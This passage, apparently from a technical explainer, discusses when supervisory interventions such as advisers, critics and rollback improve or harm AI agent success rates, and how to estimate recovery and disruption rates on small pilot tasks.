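A more capable agent needs a better adviser. When Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM with Claude Sonnet 4 as the supervisor, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2. The stronger agent had fewer failures for the adviser to fix, and the adviser may not have known much that the agent didn't. Wink's small net effect at Meta also fits the formula, since most sessions had nothing to correct.

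### Testing an intervention on a small pilot

Because $r$ and $d$ are hard to guess, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. The developer runs each task with and without the intervention and switches it on only if the agent's failure rate is clearly above $d/(r+d)$. They also suggest forbidding interventions in the first two steps. If $d$ is larger than $r$, they recommend using any spare computation to make several complete attempts and choose the best.

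On the pilot tasks, the formula gives the same answer as comparing the two success rates. It becomes useful for predicting what would happen if the tasks became easier or harder, but that prediction assumes that $r$ and $d$ stay the same.

A pilot also yields a poor estimate of $d$ when the agent rarely succeeds. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three on each of the 50 tasks, of which 16 succeeded without the intervention. Nine disruptions out of 16 give the reported 56 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot, but on all 202 tasks it gained 2.1 points with the critic's original probabilities and 1.1 with the recalibrated ones. A pilot of this size can detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

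Agents also vary from run to run, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions would happen without an intervention. In Canale and Soulis's test, agents that repeated their own action from a random point in a failed run went on to succeed 27.7 percent of the time. A pilot should therefore include a second set of runs without the intervention to measure how often results change on their own.

The measured rates apply only to the agent and the kind of task in the pilot. A developer who changes the model has to measure them again, because the restart rule that slightly helped GPT-5.6 Luna would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 42 points on the same tasks.
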